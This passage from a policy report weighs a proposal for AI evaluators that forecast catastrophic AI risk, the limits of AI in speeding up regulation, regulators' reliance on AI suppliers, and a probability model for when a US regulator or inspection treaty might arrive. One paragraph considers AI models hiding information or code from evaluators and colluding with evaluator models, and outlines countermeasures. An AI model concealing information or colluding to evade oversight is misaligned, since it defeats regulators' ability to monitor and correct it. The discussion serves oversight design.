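5. If the figure passes a threshold, the regulator pauses frontier development and human auditors investigate.
6. Work resumes once the forecast risk of resuming has fallen for a fixed period.

The forecasts have to be as precise as a contract on a betting market. In Abaluck's example, the condition is that OpenAI releases a model called GPT-7 before 1 June 2028 without stronger biological safeguards. The outcome is an AI-assisted biological incident that kills at least a million people by 1 June 2029, with access to GPT-7 as a substantial cause.

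The evaluators would run on secure computers with no outgoing network connection, because a developer might otherwise learn a rival's secrets through an evaluator built on its own model. Only the probabilities and sealed explanations for the regulator would leave the system.

The evidence that AI can make such forecasts is promising but incomplete. Abaluck uses ForecastBench, a public test that compares forecasts by people and AI models. Its measure is the Brier score, which for yes-or-no questions is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. The best models of 2025 and 2026 did about as well as the median member of the public, but worse than superforecasters. This comparison is indirect because the human forecasts all date from July 2024, and Abaluck had to link the two periods through two models that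 took part together in six later rounds.

Inside information might help the evaluators match superforecasters. Abaluck would check this first on events that happen often, such as release dates, test scores of unreleased models and minor security incidents. Another possible test is to predict how well one model can improve the training of another. Anthropic reported that its Mythos preview made one small training program about 52 times faster, while a skilled human made it four times faster. If evaluators cannot predict numbers like these better than outside forecasters, there is little reason to trust their forecasts of disasters. Until the evaluators match superforecasters, Abaluck would supplement their forecasts with less frequent human ones.

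Even if an evaluator forecasts common events accurately, its disaster forecasts would remain largely untested. Suppose it puts the risk of a catastrophe at 1 per cent a year when the true figure is 5 per cent. There would still be a 60 per cent chance of ten years passing without a catastrophe, so a decade without one would be weak evidence that the estimate was right.

Abaluck sets no fixed threshold. He says that a risk of extinction above 10 per cent within a year would demand immediate action, but recognises that a much lower risk could also justify a shutdown. One option he mentions for combining risks is to use the largest single one, which can understate the overall risk. Five independent risks of 4 per cent each would count as 4 per cent, although the chance of at least one disaster is about 18 per cent.

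Companies would have a strong incentive to hide information from the evaluators, and AI models might hide it too. Abaluck proposes audits of the records, heavy fines, suspension of a developer's authorisation and criminal liability for deliberate concealment. He doubts that anyone can entirely prevent models from hiding code. Models might also collude with the evaluators. To make this harder, he would use evaluators of different origins, keep their identities secret from developers and set off alarms if any communication occurred.

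The plan would do little to speed up the founding of a regulator. Developers could try it voluntarily, but compulsory access, authorisation for training runs and penalties would need legal authority. It would mainly save time once a regulator existed, because a threshold agreed in advance could let the regulator make its first binding decision within days of a warning. Under the EU's law on online platforms, the first binding decision took about 11 months. A developer could still go to court, and a judge might hesitate to uphold a costly pause based on a probability that nobody can verify.

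### Would AI shorten the building of institutions?

The optimistic argument is that AI tools could help oversight bodies that are short of staff, as the office proposed in the July version of the FRONTIER Act probably would be. With these tools, a few officials could more easily compare foreign laws, prepare drafts and sort thousands of comments. Using AI to draft technical standards, which were late in the EU, could sometimes save months.

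*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) makes a more ambitious version of the argument, that future AI systems will do many compliance tasks cheaply and with little supervision. Regulation would then cost companies less, which could weaken their opposition to it. The paper suggests that lawmakers could pass rules that take effect only once AI can largely automate compliance. Legislatures might accept such a law sooner, but the wait between the founding law and binding powers could be longer. The argument is weaker for the measures that frontier developers fear most, because software cannot make it cheap to delay a release or pause a training run.

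The main counterargument is that writing is seldom the slowest step. The table below draws on earlier regulators and treaties. Its last column is a rough judgement of the time AI could save, because nobody has measured this.

| Step | Example | Time | Likely saving from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study the problem and design a body | Britain's Warnock committee on embryology | 2 years | Moderate |
| Turn the design into law | From the Warnock report to the 1990 Act | Over 6 years | Small |
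| Ratify a treaty | Chemical Weapons Convention | 4 years 3 months | Very small |
| Write technical standards | EU rules for listed high-risk uses of AI | Duties postponed by 16 months | Possibly large |
| Start inspections | International Atomic Energy Agency, after its founding | 5 years | Moderate |

In the British embryology case, just over nine years passed between the appointment of the Warnock committee and the authority's first day of licensing. If AI had cut the committee's two years by the UAE's full 70 per cent, the whole process would have been about 17 months, or roughly 15 per cent, shorter. Even this estimate is generous, because the committee spent part of its time trying to reach agreement.

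Congress in 2026 is a more direct example, because lawmakers already had several detailed proposals and another draft would not have settled their disputes over preemption and committee jurisdiction. In *Send Them In*, Leicht warns that an aggressive intervention might not survive opposition from those who want faster AI development, that a clumsy one could destabilise the industry, and that a large role for security agencies would weaken democratic control. He would start by empowering outside evaluators and securing their access to laboratories, which depends on political agreement.

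Supporters of AI tools can answer that bargaining also involves analysis. Negotiators could use AI to compare hundreds of possible compromises, estimate who would gain from each and translate texts overnight. This might have helped in the chemical weapons talks, which had many parties and complicated inspection rules. It would help less with the nuclear test-ban treaty, because the text is finished but some governments refuse to ratify it. Opponents of a law can also use AI to generate amendments, legal objections and comments faster than officials can respond.

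The need for public trust limits how fast governments can automate, even where they control the process. Maryam Al Hammadi, the UAE minister in charge of the AI lawmaking project, told the World Economic Forum that authority "must always remain firmly human". She later gave the example of an AI agent that issues business licences. Applicants would still need to know who was responsible and be able to challenge a mistaken or biased decision. These protections take time, but removing them would make people less willing to accept the result.

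AI is therefore more likely to shorten the time between an oversight body's founding law and its first useful work than the time needed to pass that law. This could save a small agency with secure funding considerable time. For an international inspectorate, the time saved would probably be small compared with the years needed to negotiate and ratify a treaty.

### Regulators that depend on the companies they supervise

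An oversight body that adopts AI may have to buy it from the companies it oversees. Abaluck's evaluators would be built on frontier models, which only a few companies make. Using several suppliers reduces each one's influence but does not help if all their models miss the same problems, for example because the companies trained them on similar data.

Dependence also gives the supplier leverage. A company could raise its prices, withdraw a model or change it in an update, and a regulator might have to repeat months of validation. A regulator can also lose access for political reasons. An oversight body that had been using Anthropic's most advanced models for inspections would have lost them during the US restrictions of June 2026.

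The UAE and Albania have worked closely with outside companies on their AI systems. WAM's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026) reports that the government wrote its plan for AI lawmaking with the consultancy PwC and Presight, a subsidiary of the AI group G42. PwC is also helping to design the system. Rama said that Albania was developing its procurement system with Microsoft. A company that helps design software for drafting laws may influence which problems the software flags and which amendments it suggests, including for laws that apply to the company. These partnerships don't prove improper influence, and few governments could build such systems alone.

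A regulator could reduce the risk by running open-weight models on its own computers, where no supplier can withdraw or alter them. These models tend to be less capable than the best commercial ones, which matters most when the regulator is checking whether a frontier model is hiding something. Alternatively, government could train its own specialised models and employ people who can check them. That would cost more and take longer, losing some of the speed that made AI attractive to the regulator.

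## A worked estimate for 2036 and 2041

The simple model below combines the historical evidence and the forecasts into a rough probability that an oversight body will exist by a given date. It is an illustration, and some of its inputs are little more than informed guesses. With mid-range inputs, it gives a 48 per cent chance that governments will have legally established a body by the end of 2036 and a 62 per cent chance by the end of 2041. The chances are slightly higher for a US regulator and much lower for an international inspectorate.

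### How the model works

Governments can found an oversight body without a major disaster or in response to one. Let A be the chance that they have done the first by a given date, and B the chance that they have done the second. If the two are independent, the chance that the body exists is:

F(T) = 1 − (1 − A(T)) × (1 − B(T))

T is the number of years since December 2026, so it is 10 for the end of 2036 and 15 for the end of 2041. The formula multiplies together the chances that each route has failed and subtracts the result from 1.

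The first route depends only on λ (lambda), the annual rate at which governments found such a body without a disaster:

A(T) = 1 − e^(−λT)

This is the continuous version of the annual-rate formula used for the historical cases. At 5 per cent a year it gives 39 per cent over ten years instead of 40.

The second route has three inputs:

B(T) = q × S(T − L)

S is the chance that a major AI disaster has happened by a given date, q is the chance that the disaster leads to the body, and L is the shock lag in years. A disaster counts only if it happens at least L years before the deadline, because lawmakers need time to respond.

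The values of S come from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of May and June 2026, which also asked about an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62 per cent chance. Assuming it happens, experts gave a 25 per cent chance that it will happen by 2031 and a 50 per cent chance that it will happen by 2035. Multiplying these by 62 per cent gives overall chances of 15.5 per cent by 2031 and 31 per cent by 2035. Linear interpolation between the known points gives the values for other years.

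The table uses a λ of 5 per cent, a q of 0.5 and a lag of two years, the median for the disaster-driven laws in the historical sample.

| Step | End of 2036 | End of 2041 |
|---|---|---|
| A, founding without a disaster | 39.3% | 52.8% |
| Latest useful date for a disaster | End of 2034 | End of 2039 |
| S, chance of a disaster by that date | 27.1% | 39.3% |
| B, half of S | 13.6% | 19.6% |
| F, either route | 47.6% | 62.0% |

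The possibility of a disaster adds only eight or nine percentage points to the result. Disasters led to most of the laws in the historical sample, but a future one would have to happen early enough and then prompt lawmakers to act.

### Which inputs matter most

Each row below changes the inputs named and keeps the others as they were.

| Inputs | End of 2036 | End of 2041 |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 5%, q = 0.5, L = 2 years | 48% | 62% |
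| λ = 2% | 29% | 40% |
| λ = 10% | 68% | 82% |
| q = 0.25 | 43% | 57% |
| q = 0.75 | 52% | 67% |
| L = 1 year | 49% | 63% |
| L = 5 years | 44% | 61% |
| λ = 2%, q = 0.25, L = 5 years | 21% | 32% |
| λ = 10%, q = 0.75, L = 1 year | 72% | 85% |

The annual rate affects the estimate far more than any other input. Raising it from 2 to 10 per cent adds 39 points to the 2036 estimate, while the changes to q and L move it by nine points at most.

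λ is also the kind of number forecasters are worst at estimating. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that people with a good record on AI earned it mostly by predicting the technology, and that their political forecasts have been much worse. One of Nardo's examples is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from 2025 whose technical predictions are roughly on track. It also predicted that China would centralise its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but several Chinese developers still compete independently.

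Disagreement about how likely the disaster is has less effect on the estimate. The median superforecaster gave it a 70 per cent chance by 2050, and the median member of the public gave it 35 per cent. If all three groups expected the same timing, the 2036 estimate would be 49 per cent using the superforecasters' figure and 44 per cent using the public's.

Some experts are much more worried. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey in which experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic outcomes. These outcomes include damage of more than $100 billion, but also harms that are hard to measure, such as the collapse of democratic norms. Even if a disaster were certain to happen by the end of 2034, the model's estimate for 2036 would rise only to 70 per cent, because half of disasters would still not lead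 to an institution.

AI models also forecast higher risks than experts do, at least for far larger disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that four leading models gave a median 6 per cent chance of an AI-caused catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. Their forecasts ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 per cent. Experts gave 2 per cent on a similar question.

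### Problems with the arithmetic

The two routes are probably not independent. Experts put the chance of a catastrophe on that scale by 2050 at 5 per cent if AI progresses rapidly and 1 per cent if it progresses slowly. Rapid progress would probably also make lawmakers more willing to act before any disaster. The two routes would then tend to succeed or fail together, which makes the formula's answer too high. With the same A and B but no assumption about how the routes are related, F could be anywhere from 39 to 53 per cent for 2036 and from 53 to 72 per cent for 2041.

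Uncertainty about λ also lowers the estimate. If the true rate is equally likely to be 1 or 9 per cent, the average is still 5 per cent, but the estimates fall to 43 per cent for 2036 and 55 per cent for 2041. Because the probability cannot exceed 100 per cent, the high rate raises it by less than the low rate reduces it.

Multiplying medians gives only an approximate result. For example, three experts might give the disaster a 20, 62 and 90 per cent chance by 2050 and, if it happens, a 50, 20 and 80 per cent chance, respectively, of coming by 2035. The product of the two medians is 31 per cent, as in the model, but multiplying each expert's own two answers gives 10, 12 and 72 per cent, with a median of 12. The published medians don't show how far the real panel's answers differ in this way.

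Here q is the chance that a disaster leads to a regulator within two years where none would otherwise have appeared. A forecaster might naturally estimate the chance that a regulator exists two years after a disaster, which is higher because it includes regulators that would have appeared anyway. At a λ of 5 per cent, about a tenth of the cases without a regulator would acquire one over two years with no disaster, so a q of 0.5 corresponds to a forecast of about 55 per cent.

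AI forecasters may eventually help with such questions. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they now equal or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions, but lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges. Until someone has tested them on conditional questions, their estimates of q deserve little more trust than a person's.

The model also includes only the first disaster. A second might lead to an oversight institution even if the first did not, as happened with steamboats, so the estimate is too low on this point.

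### Reading the annual rate off a forecast

A published forecast implies an annual rate. If forecasters give an event probability p over n years, the constant rate is:

λ = −ln(1 − p) / n

In June 2026, three and a half years before the deadline, Metaculus forecasters gave an international oversight agency a 47 per cent chance. That works out at about 18 per cent a year (0.635 divided by 3.5). Their 36 per cent chance of a US–China AI treaty by 2035 works out at only about 5 per cent a year.

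The treaty forecast has three dates, which makes it possible to see whether forecasters expect the rate to change:

| Period | Implied annual rate |
|---|---|
| Mid-2026 to 2030 | 3–4% |
| 2030 to 2035 | 6% |
| 2035 to 2040 | 3% |

They seem to expect the best opportunity in the early 2030s. A constant λ averages over this pattern, which adds little error to an estimate for 2036 or 2041 but would make a 2029 estimate too high.

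Forecasts like these also include treaties that follow a disaster, so putting the full implied rate into A and then adding B counts those treaties twice. If, for example, the chance of a treaty following a disaster by 2035 were 5 per cent, the rate without a disaster would fall from about 5.0 to 4.4 per cent.

### Estimates for two institutions

The US estimate is for a federal law that gives a new or existing body binding powers over frontier developers. The global estimate is for a treaty in force that lets inspectors examine frontier developers or their data centres in both the United States and China.

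| Input | US regulator | International inspectorate |
|---|---|---|
| λ, annual rate without a disaster | 6% | 1% |
| q, chance that a disaster leads to the body | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| L, years from disaster to founding | 2 | 6 |

History suggests a lower λ for the US regulator. The five technologies with a measured technology lag waited a combined 124 years for their first oversight bodies, and four of those bodies came without a disaster, a rate of 3.2 per cent a year. The rate would be lower if the sample included technologies that never got a regulator. But in February 2026, Manifold traders gave a 16 per cent chance of an "FDA for AI" by the end of 2027, which implies about 9 per cent a year. Six per cent is roughly the midpoint. The drafted bills and new Democratic majorities are reasons to go higher, while Trump's likely veto and the preemption dispute are reasons to go lower.

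A q of 0.5 allows for disasters that would not lead Congress to regulate frontier developers. Forecasters in the May survey most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. A long power failure in American cities could easily lead Congress to create a regulator, but an accident with an autonomous weapon abroad probably would not. The lag stays at two years, although the existing bills could shorten it.

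The estimate for the inspectorate starts from the 5 per cent a year implied by the treaty forecast. If half of such treaties included inspections, and half of those entered into force in time, the rate would be about 1.2 per cent. Excluding treaties that follow a disaster lowers this to roughly 1 per cent. Part of that remaining 1 per cent comes from near misses like the Cuban missile crisis, which would frighten governments but fall below the survey's threshold for a disaster.

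The values of q and L for the inspectorate are the weakest inputs. Poison gas and the atomic bomb both killed thousands of people without leading quickly to inspections, so a q of 0.2 may be too high. The six years for L include two for governments to start talks and four for the rest, the time the International Atomic Energy Agency took to form after Eisenhower's speech.

| Result | End of 2036 | End of 2041 |
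|---|---|---|
| US regulator founded in law | 53% | 67% |
| US regulator working | 48% | 65% |
| Inspection treaty in force | 12% | 19% |
| First inspection carried out | 9% | 16% |

The second row allows a year for the regulator to open, which was enough for most earlier ones. The last row allows two years before the first inspection, which is between the few weeks the chemical weapons body took and the five years the atomic energy agency took. None of the figures accounts for the chance that a body closes or loses its powers before the date in question.

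In the US estimate, the Hugging Face break-in is also too small to count as the disaster. If it does count, with the same even chance of producing a regulator, the chance of a founding law by 2036 rises from 53 to 76 per cent. Most of that added chance should fall before the end of 2028, so two years without a law would be a good reason to stop counting the break-in as a disaster.

The inspectorate estimate depends heavily on which crowd forecast supplies the rate. The 5 per cent forecast for the treaty, undiscounted, would give 41 per cent by 2036. The 18 per cent forecast for an oversight agency would give 84 per cent, but those forecasters probably had a much weaker body in mind.

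### Will powerful AI arrive first?

In the model, the chance that the US has passed a founding law reaches 50 per cent during 2036. Whether AI becomes extremely capable before then depends on the definition of "extremely capable", and definitions vary as much as they do for oversight bodies.

The earliest milestone is the "automated coder". The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, defines this as the point at which a leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August 2026, the group estimated that real progress was 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in *AI 2027*. At 75 per cent of the *AI 2027* pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

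The group's preferred method starts from how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimates that they now work at twice the normal rate, an excess of 1, and thinks the automated coder requires about 20 times the normal rate, an excess of 19. The excess must double about 4.2 times to get from 1 to 19, which would take 21 months at his estimate of five months per doubling, or until about May 2028. Much of the evidence for the current speed comes from surveys of employees at Anthropic, who may overestimate how much AI helps them. Another forecaster, Brendan, is more cautious, giving a 60 per cent chance by January 2030 and 80 per cent by January 2035.

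Forecasts for broader milestones are later and more varied. In October 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected the first "weakly general" AI system in September 2027 and the first general one in November 2030, with a range of March 2028 to October 2036 for the general system. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Experts gave an 80 per cent chance that most of their panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, with a median date of 2050 if that happens.

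In December 2024, researchers who publish at the main AI conferences gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). When they were asked instead about automating every occupation, the even-odds date was 2098.

| Milestone | Source | Even-odds or median date |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | Metaculus | September 2027 |
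| Automated coder | Kokotajlo, in AI Futures Project | Mid-2028 |
| First general AI | Metaculus | November 2030 |
| US regulator founded in law | Model above | 2036 |
| Machines better and cheaper at every task | Researchers, in Portfolio | 2042 |
| AGI, if it comes before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute | 2050 |

If advanced AI is judged by its coding ability, it will probably arrive before a US regulator is founded. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a chance of just under 30 per cent that AI will fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028. The model gives only an 11 per cent chance that a US regulator will be founded by then. Under the institute's definition of AGI, the regulator would probably come first. Answers from the institute's experts imply about a 24 per cent chance of AGI by the end of 2041, compared with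 67 per cent for a US regulator.

The later dates probably deserve less weight. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and experts had both expected slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. These forecasters could still be wrong about 2050 in either direction, since faster progress on tests and revenue does not guarantee a system that meets every part of a demanding definition. But if the experts' median is about ten years too late, the corrected date would be close to the one when the model gives inspections more than a remote chance.

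A regulator could change these dates. The AI Futures Project's forecasts are now conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible, so they exclude a government slowdown. If Congress founded a regulator in 2028 and it delayed training or releases, the later milestones could come after the forecast dates. An international inspectorate is less likely to exist in time to cause such a delay. Even by the end of 2050, its chance of existing is only 29 per cent in the model, compared with about 40 per cent for AGI on the experts' figures.
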